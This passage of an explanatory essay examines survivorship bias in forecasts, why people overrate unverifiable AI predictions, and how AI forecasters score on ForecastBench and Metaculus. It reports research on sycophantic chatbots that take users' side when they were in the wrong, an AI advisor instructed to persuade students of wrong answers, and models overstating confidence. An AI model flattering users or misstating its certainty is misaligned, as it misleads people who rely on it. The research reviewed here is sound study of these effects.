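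Denrell and Fang tested the idea on interest-rate and inflation forecasts that economists gave the *Wall Street Journal*. In a Harvard Business Review interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) says that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. The forecasters who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate. In the laboratory experiments, too, people whose wild predictions came true were on average the worst predictors.

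The forecaster Sung Won Sohn correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. According to Warwick Business School, where Denrell worked, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods. The busy jeans factory is an example of the vivid but weak clues described in the model.

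A hostile post on the market blog Daily Speculations objects that the data cover only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and that the result is partly built into the method. According to the post's quotations from the paper, a forecast counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, and the study found a correlation of 0.53 between extreme forecasts and forecast error. If the average forecast is usually fairly good, anyone whose forecasts are far from it will usually have larger errors.

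Both complaints have some merit. All the forecasters faced the same few surprises in those three years, so the study contains far fewer independent tests than forecasts, and the analyst with six hits is only one person. Bold forecasters might have done better in a period with more shocks. But the second complaint only makes the finding less surprising, not wrong, because an audience that follows bold forecasters for their hits still ends up with larger errors.

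Familiar stories fit the same pattern. On his economics blog, Cochrane (2014) quotes a magazine column about Elaine Garzarelli, who correctly called the 1987 crash but was "absolutely bullish" in October 2007. Joe Granville was famous for timing the market in the late 1970s but missed the start of the bull market in 1982. These stories are weaker evidence than they look, because a list of fallen gurus leaves out any who kept being right. The *Wall Street Journal* data are better because they include every forecaster in the survey, famous or not.

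### Checking forecasts only after a disaster

People often check forecasts only after something dramatic happens. In the crash example, they would judge everyone on the 20 crash quarters and ignore the other 980. The overreactor would then get 16 out of 20, the careful forecaster would get none, and someone who predicts a crash every quarter would get all 20. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) concludes that if people evaluate forecasts only after catastrophes, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy.

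Asking for probabilities doesn't solve the problem. A forecaster who says 14% whenever the warning sign appears is perfectly calibrated, since crashes follow 14% of the time. But if people check only the crashes, the same forecaster seems to have been badly wrong 16 times, with a Brier penalty of 0.74 each time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that just sorting forecasts by outcome before evaluating them introduces a bias. Forecasters who know that people will check only the disasters have a reason to exaggerate the risk, and they aren't penalized for it when no disaster happens.

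The same mistake makes sensible doubters look foolish. Denrell mentions people who thought Elvis or the Beatles were unlikely to succeed. They were probably right to think so given the evidence they had, but others dug up their remarks once the musicians were famous, and nobody digs up equally skeptical remarks about musicians who failed.

### When a rare hit does signal skill

Whether successful bold predictions are evidence of competence depends on who is making them. Denrell's claim that they "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all", and that even two are more likely a fluke, is therefore too strong as a general rule.

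We can add a third group to the crash example, skilled forecasters with a better warning sign. Their sign also appears before 16 of the 20 crashes but gives only 4 false alarms. They predict a crash whenever it appears, so counting the 4 crashes they miss, they are wrong in 8 quarters out of 1,000, or 0.8%. They catch as many crashes as the overreactors, so a correct crash prediction could come from either group. The next table compares the average error of successful callers with everyone's for two mixtures of forecasters.

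| Mixture of forecasters | Average error, everyone | Average error, those who called a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10% skilled, 20% overreactors, 70% careful | 3.5% | 7.1% |
| 30% skilled, 3% overreactors, 67% careful | 1.9% | 1.7% |

In the first mixture, a hit lowers the accuracy we should expect from a forecaster. It raises the chance that the forecaster is skilled from 10% to 33%, but it also raises the chance that the forecaster is an overreactor from 20% to 67%, and it rules out the careful majority. The second mixture has so few overreactors that a hit slightly raises the accuracy we should expect.

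Skilled forecasters and overreactors collect hits at the same rate, so counting more hits doesn't help to tell them apart, but counting false alarms does. When skilled forecasters predict a crash, they are right 80% of the time, compared with 14% for overreactors. To judge someone who called the last crash, it therefore helps to know how often they have predicted crashes that never came.

Denrell's own examples fit this. Nobody wins the Olympic 100 meters by luck, he says, because runners need real ability to qualify. The field is like a mixture with hardly any overreactors. Results in trading vary much more for reasons other than skill. He also thinks well of Nate Silver, who correctly predicted all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election. Silver's forecasts were close to what many others were saying, but more precise, and there were 50 of them to check rather than one bold call against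 the crowd.

A long run of success is more convincing than a single hit, but it can also begin with luck, because a firm that has one lucky year starts the next with an advantage. Denrell summarizes a 2012 paper he wrote with Liu, which showed that when early success makes later success more likely, the very highest performers are not the most skilled on average. An advisor might get a television slot or better-informed contacts after one famous call. This may be one reason the better-known experts in Tetlock's study tended to be less accurate.

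The error counts above treat a missed crash and a false alarm as equally bad, but for some clients a missed crash is much worse. A client who would lose more than about six times as much in an unexpected crash as by preparing for one that never comes should prepare every time the warning sign appears, as the overreactor advises. That client would make the same decision using the careful forecaster's 14%, and clients whose losses fall below that ratio could use the same figure to see that they needn't prepare.

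### Funds that closed

Investment funds make survivorship easier to measure, because researchers can find the past returns of funds that no longer exist. Fund companies tend to close or merge funds that do badly. Anyone who averages the past returns of the funds on sale today therefore leaves out many of the worst ones. The size of the error is simple to work out:

overstatement = share of funds that closed × (survivors' average return − closed funds' average return)

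Suppose 40 of 100 funds closed, and the survivors earned 7% a year while the closed funds had been earning 4%. The average for all 100 is 5.8%, so looking only at the survivors overstates the average return by 1.2 percentage points a year.

*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) found that leaving out closed US mutual funds overstated average returns by 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples and by about 1 point a year in samples longer than fifteen years. The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds tend to close after several bad years rather than one. A one-point difference adds up over time. After 20 years, $10,000 grows to about $38,700 at 7% a year and $32,100 at 6%.

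That is the error in an average, and an investor who looks at the best surviving fund can be much further off. Powdthavee and Riyanto point out that a financial firm could offer funds of randomly chosen stocks and advertise the ones that happened to beat the market. If it started 32 funds, each with an even chance of beating the market in any year, on average one would beat it five years in a row. The firm could report that fund's returns accurately, but an investor would need to know about the other 31 funds to see that the returns were due to chance.

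## Do people overrate AI predictions they cannot check, and why?

A chatbot makes most of its predictions in private conversations, so users can't look up how they turned out the way an investor can look up the funds a company has closed. Without a record, users often judge the predictions by how much the AI agrees with them and how convincing its explanation sounds, as experiments since 2021 show.

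### Judging a model by whether it agrees

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 people to predict whether one speed dater would want to see another again. The dates were real, so the researchers knew the answers. Participants read a profile, made a prediction, saw a machine-learning model's prediction, and could then change their own. They never learned whether they or the model had been right.

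The first 20 questions were ones that people in a pilot study had answered confidently. The majority answer was right on 14 and wrong on 6. Lu and Yin scripted three models that agreed with the majority to different degrees. Each model was right on a different set of 14 questions.

| Model agreed with the majority on | Model right, of the 14 the majority got right | Model right, of the 6 the majority got wrong |
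|---|---|---|
| 20 questions | 14 | 0 |
| 14 questions | 11 | 3 |
| 8 questions | 8 | 6 |

People could have learned the most from the third model, since it was right about everything that most people got wrong. But participants thought the first model was more accurate. They also followed it more closely on ten further questions, for which all three models gave identical predictions. When their own answer differed from the model's, people who had seen the most agreeable model switched about half a standard deviation more often than people who had seen the least agreeable one, and they followed it more even when it was wrong.

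Agreement isn't a foolish thing to look at. If a user is right with probability q, a model is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, then on yes-or-no questions:

agreement = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

A user who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90%-accurate model on 74% of questions and with a 60%-accurate model on only 56%, so more agreement suggests a better model. Agreement becomes a poor guide if the model shares the user's mistakes, or if users assume that the answers they feel sure about must be right. The model that participants agreed with most and the one they agreed with least were both right 70% of the time, but participants agreed with the first 90% of the time and the second 45%. Anyone who took their own answers as correct would have overrated the first model by 20 points and underrated the second by 25.

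In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 questions. Participants then followed the accurate model more than the inaccurate one, and Lu and Yin found no clear sign that earlier agreement still mattered. People seem to have judged the model by that one figure instead of by how often it had agreed with them.

The rule was less simple in a third experiment, with 402 people and no feedback. Disagreeing with the model on questions they felt sure about made people rely on it less, but only if they also felt sure about the questions where it agreed with them.

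Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) got a different result in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*. They had 493 people predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. Ten of the first 15 cases were hard, and the researchers arranged for the model to agree with each participant on nine, five or one of those ten. Only some participants learned what had happened to each defendant.

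Without outcome feedback, the model's agreement with participants made them more confident in their own predictions. Their confidence was 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale when the model agreed with them on five hard cases than when it agreed on one. The researchers detected no such effect when participants received feedback. Agreement did little to make people follow the model, with or without feedback.

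Differences in design may explain why the two experiments seem to conflict. Lu and Yin's models agreed with people on questions the people felt sure about, where agreement seems to show that the model is competent. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on questions people found hard, where it could just mean that both had made the same guess. They also told participants that the model was well calibrated, which gave participants another reason to trust it. Both experiments used models that gave simple predictions for one narrow task, unlike a chatbot that can argue for its answers.

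### One prediction from three sources

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, tested whether people would believe an AI prediction that had no basis. Their 238 participants gave their birth details, took a short personality test and played a simulated investment game. Each then read three predictions about their future investing, one supposedly from an AI model, one from astrology and one from their personality profile. The researchers had prepared the predictions in advance, and all three made the same claims apart from the introduction. Half the participants read that they were rational investors whose portfolios would beat the average "in the long run", while the rest read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average.

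On a seven-point scale, participants rated the validity of the flattering AI prediction at about 5.1. They rated the astrological version 0.66 points lower and the personality version about the same as the AI's. Unflattering predictions scored 1.19 points lower, whatever the source. Participants also rated the predictions as slightly more personalized than valid, although none had been personalized. They rated the source's reliability lower, so they apparently believed the predictions more than they trusted the source.

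People who believed the astrological or personality prediction tended to believe the AI one too. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that belief in AI resembles superstition, but it is weak evidence because each participant read much the same prediction three times. Anyone who already felt like a rational investor had a reason to accept all three. Better evidence is that people with stronger paranormal beliefs rated the AI prediction as more valid, by about 0.4 points per standard deviation of belief. Neither more analytical thinkers nor people who knew more about AI were significantly more skeptical.

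Like Forer's class experiment with identical personality sketches, this one had no comparison group that received genuine predictions. It shows that people will believe an AI prediction that isn't based on anything, but not whether they would find a well-founded prediction more convincing.

### Longer answers, more confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in AI answers with the answers' actual accuracy. They showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now well out of date, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right.

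People generally overestimated how likely the models' answers were to be right, and they could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC, which measures how well they told the two apart, was about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC for the models' internal probabilities was 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations didn't convey it.

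The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which answers were wrong. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and level of confidence.

People's overestimates of the models may partly reflect the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions covering the whole range from easy for the models to ones they were unsure of, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant who expected the models to do as well as they do on ordinary questions would have overrated them on these. Current models are also far more accurate, so the size of the overestimate in 2024 is a poor guide to its size today. People's difficulty in telling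 good answers from bad depends less on the choice of questions, and it hasn't gone away. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a user study of AI answers built from retrieved documents, found that people's trust didn't always match the objective quality of the answers.

### An advisor that was wrong every time

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how feedback affects trust in a chatbot. Students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for whichever answer they assigned.

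In the third of their four experiments, the advisor argued for the correct answer in all of the first four discussions or in none of them. Some students learned the correct answer after each discussion. The fifth discussion was about a question that the student had already answered correctly, and students were 95% sure of their answers on average. In this discussion, the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many of the 203 students in these conversations it persuaded.

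| | Advisor had been right four times | Advisor had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. Without feedback, the advisor lost no trust by being wrong four times in a row. Feedback protected students from the bad advisor, but it also seems to have made them trust the good one too much. Two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of because of four good answers and a persuasive argument.

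In their first two experiments, Jones and colleagues used questions that students were unsure of, and students were even easier to persuade. Without feedback, about nine in ten accepted the advisor's answer, regardless of its track record. With feedback, 95% accepted it from an advisor that had always been right, and 61% still accepted it from one that had always been wrong.

Students' trust in the advisor mostly started high and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes. The researchers had expected students to start out wary and trust the advisor more as it proved itself.

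After the second experiment, which had no feedback, students rated how often the advisor had said incorrect things, from 1 to 7. They gave 3.0 to the advisor that had been right in the first four discussions and 4.0 to the one that had been wrong in all four. In the first experiment, students who got feedback gave the bad advisor 5.6. This is close to a direct measure of overrating, since students without feedback put an advisor with a terrible record in the middle of the scale. They had noticed a problem with the advisor, but they followed its advice just as much.

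In Yaniv and Kleinberger's older experiments, people could tell good advisors from bad ones without feedback. Jones and colleagues suggest this was because participants were guessing the dates of historical events, and an advisor who dated the signing of the US Constitution to 1450 was obviously unreliable. A choice between two answers reveals much less about an advisor's accuracy, and a chatbot can explain away an answer that looks wrong. Argument clearly mattered in the third experiment, where the advisor persuaded 42% of students through conversation but only 17% with a bare message stating the answer.

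These students were discussing questions with known answers, not forecasts, and the advisor was allowed to deceive them. Ordinary chatbots don't usually try to convince people of falsehoods. But anyone who asks for a forecast is in the no-feedback condition at least until the event is due.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

If people trust a model that agrees with them, it matters how readily chatbots agree. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 language models with human advice-givers. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models took the poster's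 side in 51% of them.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects of this flattery. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their behavior or didn't. Those who got the flattering version became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. In that experiment and one using imagined conflicts, flattery raised people's trust in the AI's competence by 6% to 8%, and their stated likelihood of returning with similar questions by 13%.

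The unflattering chatbot disapproved of what the user had done, so part of the gap may come from criticism lowering trust rather than flattery raising it. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version for comparison because people often read neutral replies as approval.

Agreement may lead people to trust forecasts more than their accuracy warrants, but this is an inference. Cheng and colleagues studied advice about personal conflicts, which can't be checked against an outcome the way a forecast eventually can. But Lu and Yin held accuracy constant, and their participants still thought the more agreeable model was more accurate. If chatbots endorse people's expectations about the future as readily as they endorse their behavior, people who judge chatbots by agreement should overrate them.

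Suppose a user has hunches about yes-or-no events and is right 60% of the time. One chatbot ignores the hunches and is right 70% of the time, while another agrees with 95% of them, whether or not they are right.

| Chatbot | Agrees with the user | Is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 54% | 70% |
| Flattering | 95% | 59% |

The flattering chatbot does little more than repeat users' own opinions, and it is almost exactly as accurate as they are. It still wins easily when people judge chatbots by agreement.

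The experiment on rearrests suggests instead that agreement raises people's confidence in themselves but hardly changes how much they rely on the AI. A user who asks whether a business idea will succeed, and is told that it will, might overrate the idea rather than the chatbot. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments overrated both their own judgment and the AI to some extent.

### Hindsight and memory when there is a transcript

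Hindsight bias should be easier to correct with a chatbot than with a pundit, because the conversation usually leaves a transcript. A user who read "40%" but remembers "69%" can scroll back and check. But someone who feels sure they remember a forecast has little reason to do so. A user can also ask the same question on several days and get different probabilities. The transcripts will then contain one forecast that looks good afterward, and the user may remember only that one.

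A transcript also can't correct the feeling that anyone could have seen the outcome coming, because it doesn't show what the user would have thought without the chatbot.

Selective recall helps pundits who warn of crashes, and it should also raise trust in a chatbot that warns, but it works against advisors who reassure. If a chatbot says that an old boiler should last another winter, the user will think of that prediction if the boiler breaks down, but probably won't if it keeps running. Chatbots that tell users what they want to hear presumably reassure more, so selective recall may not help them as much as it helps the pundits.

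A user's memory is the only record most AI predictions in private chats will ever have. The volunteers who audited Australian psychics could find old predictions in libraries because the psychics had published them. Outsiders have no such archive of these chats, and even a user who remembers every prediction can't judge an AI's accuracy from a dozen checkable ones.

Users can also judge a chatbot by its answers to things they can check, such as whether a spreadsheet formula works. In the experiment with the persuasive advisor, four correct answers made students more willing to accept a fifth. If trust carries over in the same way from formulas to forecasts, people could overrate a chatbot's forecasts without ever seeing whether one came true. This is also an inference, since the students' questions were all of one kind. Trusting the forecasts because the formulas worked would be reasonable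 only if skill at formulas went with skill at forecasting.

### How chatbots word their uncertainty

Users have some control over how vague a chatbot's predictions are. A chatbot will generally give a probability and a deadline if asked, but the user still needs to know whether the probability is reliable.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested this by asking 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence in each answer, then computing Brier scores. Two models scored better than the human tester. Several others were right reasonably often but scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random and stated a suitably low confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so users can't assume that a chatbot that often answers correctly will be right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

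On some tasks, an AI model's stated confidence is not even higher when it is right than when it is wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examined how six leading models judged the age of an author. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Some models were reliably more confident overall than others, so a high number mostly reflected which model the user had asked. This was one narrow and unusual task, but it suggests that people comparing chatbots could prefer one merely because it states higher confidence. Price and Stone's students similarly preferred the more confident of two equally accurate financial advisors.

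A chatbot asked how sure it is of an answer it has just given may also overstate its confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six models with public weights. The models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers that appeared to come from the user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence level considerably reduced the overconfidence.

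Most users never ask an AI for a numerical confidence estimate, so they have to judge its confidence from its wording. Steyvers and colleagues found that people understand this wording well enough when it is informative. They had the models begin explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and participants adjusted their confidence accordingly. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They didn't answer more questions correctly, because they had no better answer to replace a doubtful one.

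A chatbot can also make a vague prediction feel specific by adding details the user has given it. The medium in the philosopher David Johnson's example had to wait for someone in the audience to mention a husband called Sam, whereas a chatbot's user may already have described a marriage, a job and a quarrel with a manager. "Expect some tension at work before things improve" sounds much more insightful with the manager's name in it, although the name doesn't change how likely it is to be right. Lee and colleagues' participants found a prediction personal even when it contained no real details about them, so one that included some would probably impress them more.

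### Lucky users and retired models

Survivorship requires a large number of predictions, and chatbots make far more than any pundit could. Suppose a million users each get five yes-or-no predictions from a chatbot that does no better than a coin flip. About 31,250 of them will get five correct predictions, and about as many will get five wrong ones. This assumes that the predictions concern separate events, such as each user's own job application. If everyone asks about the same election, most will get similar answers, which will be right or wrong together.

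The lucky users may be reasoning soundly from the evidence they have. Someone who starts out thinking the chatbot is equally likely to be a coin flipper or a forecaster who is right 70% of the time should, after five correct predictions, be 84% sure that it is the forecaster. All 31,250 lucky users reach the wrong conclusion because none of them can see the other 968,750 users' results.

The effect grows if disappointed users leave. Suppose everyone who saw fewer than three correct predictions stops asking. Half the users remain, and the predictions they received were right 69% of the time. If they judged the chatbot by that experience, they would overrate it by 19 points, even if they remembered and interpreted every prediction correctly. Reviews from current users would have the same bias.

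Companies also retire AI models before anyone can score their longer-term forecasts. Jones and colleagues ran their first three experiments with GPT-4.5 but had to switch to GPT-5 for the fourth because OpenAI had deprecated the older model. A model that makes a ten-year forecast will almost certainly be unavailable by the time the forecast resolves, so the result won't help anyone decide whether to consult it.

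Users may still credit or blame the product, which keeps its name when the model changes. An old model's mistakes could make people underrate a better successor, and its successes could give an untested successor an unearned reputation. *ConfidenceBench* found that larger models and those that reasoned for longer were generally better calibrated, but newer ones weren't always. So a new model's probabilities don't automatically deserve more trust than those of the model it replaced.

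### Reasons to expect less overrating

Many people are wary of AI, which should lower their estimate of its accuracy. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 people read AI-written advice that was attributed to either an AI or a person. They rated the adviser's competence about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they believed it was an AI. People also sometimes abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, a reaction known as *algorithm aversion*.

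But wariness doesn't always change what people do. Advice labeled as coming from an AI shifted readers' view of the conflict about as much as advice labeled as human. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI advisor persuaded participants in 83% of discussions, and human advisors did so in 65%. Nobody had told participants which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those talking to the AI worked it out. A survey of trust in AI might therefore find little overrating even where people rely on it too much.

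People can also spot some errors. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants rated genuine answers as more accurate than hallucinations (answers the AI had made up) in all five conditions. The gap was smaller among people with a stronger need for definite answers, but it didn't disappear. Students in the first two experiments with the persuasive advisor also resisted falsehoods to some extent. In their first discussion, about a question they felt sure of, 84% accepted the advisor's view when it contradicted them and was right, compared with 57% when it was wrong. When they were unsure of their own answer, this difference disappeared. This is a problem for forecasts, because people tend to ask for them when they don't know what will happen.

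High trust in AI predictions isn't a mistake if the predictions are good, and AI systems have done well in some scored forecasting contests. None of the experiments described here compares people's trust in a current chatbot's forecasts with the accuracy of those forecasts. The experiments show that trust can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to accuracy, but not whether it is too high on average.

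The simplest remedy is to warn people, and most chatbots already carry a warning. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested fuller warnings on 500 people who were considering using a language model for health information. The warnings lowered trust, especially when they described risks to health, but people felt no more confident about deciding when to rely on the model.

A general warning may do as much harm as good if an AI is much better at some things than others. Suppose a chatbot is right about 95% of factual questions and 60% of forecasts, and a user expects 90% for both. If a warning lowers both expectations to 75%, the user will overrate its forecasts by 15 points instead of 30, but underrate its factual answers by 20 points instead of 5. The user would need to see separate scores for facts and forecasts to correct both expectations.

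## How do AI forecasters do when they are scored, and what can a good score hide?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on the kinds of questions used in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from *superforecasters*, people with a record of high accuracy in scored forecasting tournaments. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported that professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the best AI bots by only 0.26 points a question in summer 2026. In mid-2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

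So high trust in an AI forecast could sometimes be justified. But these scores only measure how particular systems did on particular questions, and judging how far they apply to other systems or questions requires some knowledge of the contests.

### Why past events make a poor test

The quickest way to score an AI forecaster is to ask about events that have already happened, but its training data may contain the answers. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model's official training cutoff is only an estimate, and that later training can add newer facts. A web search may also return an article updated after the event. Telling a model to ignore such information doesn't work well. A Metaculus (2026) review of research on AI forecasting cites a paper that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to answer as if they had not seen the outcome.

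A few leaked answers can matter a lot. If a system would have a Brier score of 0.10 without leaks but finds the answers to one question in ten, its score improves to 0.09. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) that the gap between the best language model and superforecasters was then 0.02, so an improvement of 0.01 would have closed half of it.

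Several early claims that AI had matched top forecasters came from tests on past events. In one test of 177 questions, where lower scores are better, the human crowd scored 0.0952 and the AI scored 0.0999. The AI beat the crowd, with a score of 0.0934, only after the researchers adjusted its probabilities, which they didn't do for the crowd. Another researcher found that the result didn't hold on different questions. In a more careful study, a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111, but 1.65% of the search results leaked later information. A system can read many search results for each question, so leaks may have affected a larger share of the questions. Metaculus considers this the best of these studies but doesn't treat any of them as conclusive.

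### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, gives entrants 500 yes-or-no questions, all about the future. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, inflation expectations or counts of riots. The rest are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One example is whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date.

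Superforecasters have taken part once, in July 2024. Thirty-nine of them worked on 200 questions over nine days, and the benchmark uses their median forecast for each question. Those medians scored 0.096 overall. The best AI model at the time scored 0.122, about the same as the general public's median forecast.

Today's AI systems answer different questions from the superforecasters, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that on the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. For the leading AI system, built by Cassi AI, the difference was −0.0220 on its own, later questions. Both were about 0.02 better than the market, and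 the gap between them is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

Most dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how other forecasters did on them. It then compares a 2026 system with the 2024 superforecasters through a chain of models that answered overlapping sets of questions.

When the institute compared Cassi AI's system with the superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, a result at least that favorable to one side would turn up by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These figures don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference.

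### How the Metaculus tournaments work

Metaculus has professionals and bots forecast the same questions at about the same time. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

The bot team was the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer. This guards against survivorship bias. If the organizers had picked the top ten on the shared questions, some bots would have made the team because they were lucky on the same questions used to compare them with the professionals.

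For a yes-or-no question, the score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to whatever happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means the professionals did better. The table's last column translates each average score into a typical case where the professionals gave 60% to the outcome that occurred.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability when the professionals said 60% |
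|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four tournaments but in neither of the last two. The summer p-value was 0.935, so a gap of that size or larger would be common between equally good teams. The test is not very precise, though. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which in the 60% example puts the bots' true level between 57% and 61%. The professionals also did better on 64% of the spring questions, as Metaculus reports, but the bots tended to win by larger margins.

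Individual professionals still do well. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer tournament, compared with nine in spring.

Humans and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which has only about fifty questions a season, so luck has a large effect on the exact placings. In spring 2026 humans took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot was leading the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, but he has since changed his mind.

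### The human side of the comparison is from 2024

In *Not So Fast* (2026), the company Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI systems match superforecasters. It points out that AI systems keep improving while the superforecasters' results are a snapshot from July 2024. It also complains that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work.

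The second complaint is overstated. Karger and colleagues report that about halfway through the nine days, the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts and reasoning and discuss each question. But according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), only about eight people answered each question, while even the company's basic client projects use at least 16.

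ForecastBench shows that AI systems in 2026 match how superforecasters did in 2024, but superforecasters may do better now that they can use AI too. In an experiment with 991 people that Metaculus cites, help from GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. The institute behind ForecastBench announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but the results don't appear to be public yet.

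The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where the professionals are current and can work together. In July, Good Judgment cited those tournaments as evidence that professionals were leading "by a large margin". That was true up to mid-2025, but the margin has since almost disappeared.

### Entrants can see the market price

Each market question on ForecastBench comes with the market price from the day the institute compiled the questions, ten days before forecasts are due. This price is a strong baseline. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, three of which supply questions to ForecastBench. The platforms' forecasts were well calibrated overall but had systematic errors in some important areas.

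An AI forecaster can get a good score by copying market prices. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts from GPT-4.5, the best model in their 2025 comparison, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Its forecast matched the market price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

To see how much the price is worth, it helps to use the scale on which ForecastBench now publishes its results. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as:

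Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. The score isn't the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. The table shows scores on market questions in August 2026, as Dominus reports them, with the equivalent Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
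| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copies the price | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The institute's own models did little better than saying 50% every time when they weren't given the market price. These are basic models that can't search for news, so the result doesn't apply to the best systems. The models did much better when they were given the price, but their changes to it made their forecasts less accurate, on average, than the price itself.

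Dominus then tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions against the market. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate. This test was slightly harder than beating the price in the prompt, because it used the price from the day forecasts were due, ten days later. But 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the older price from the prompt.

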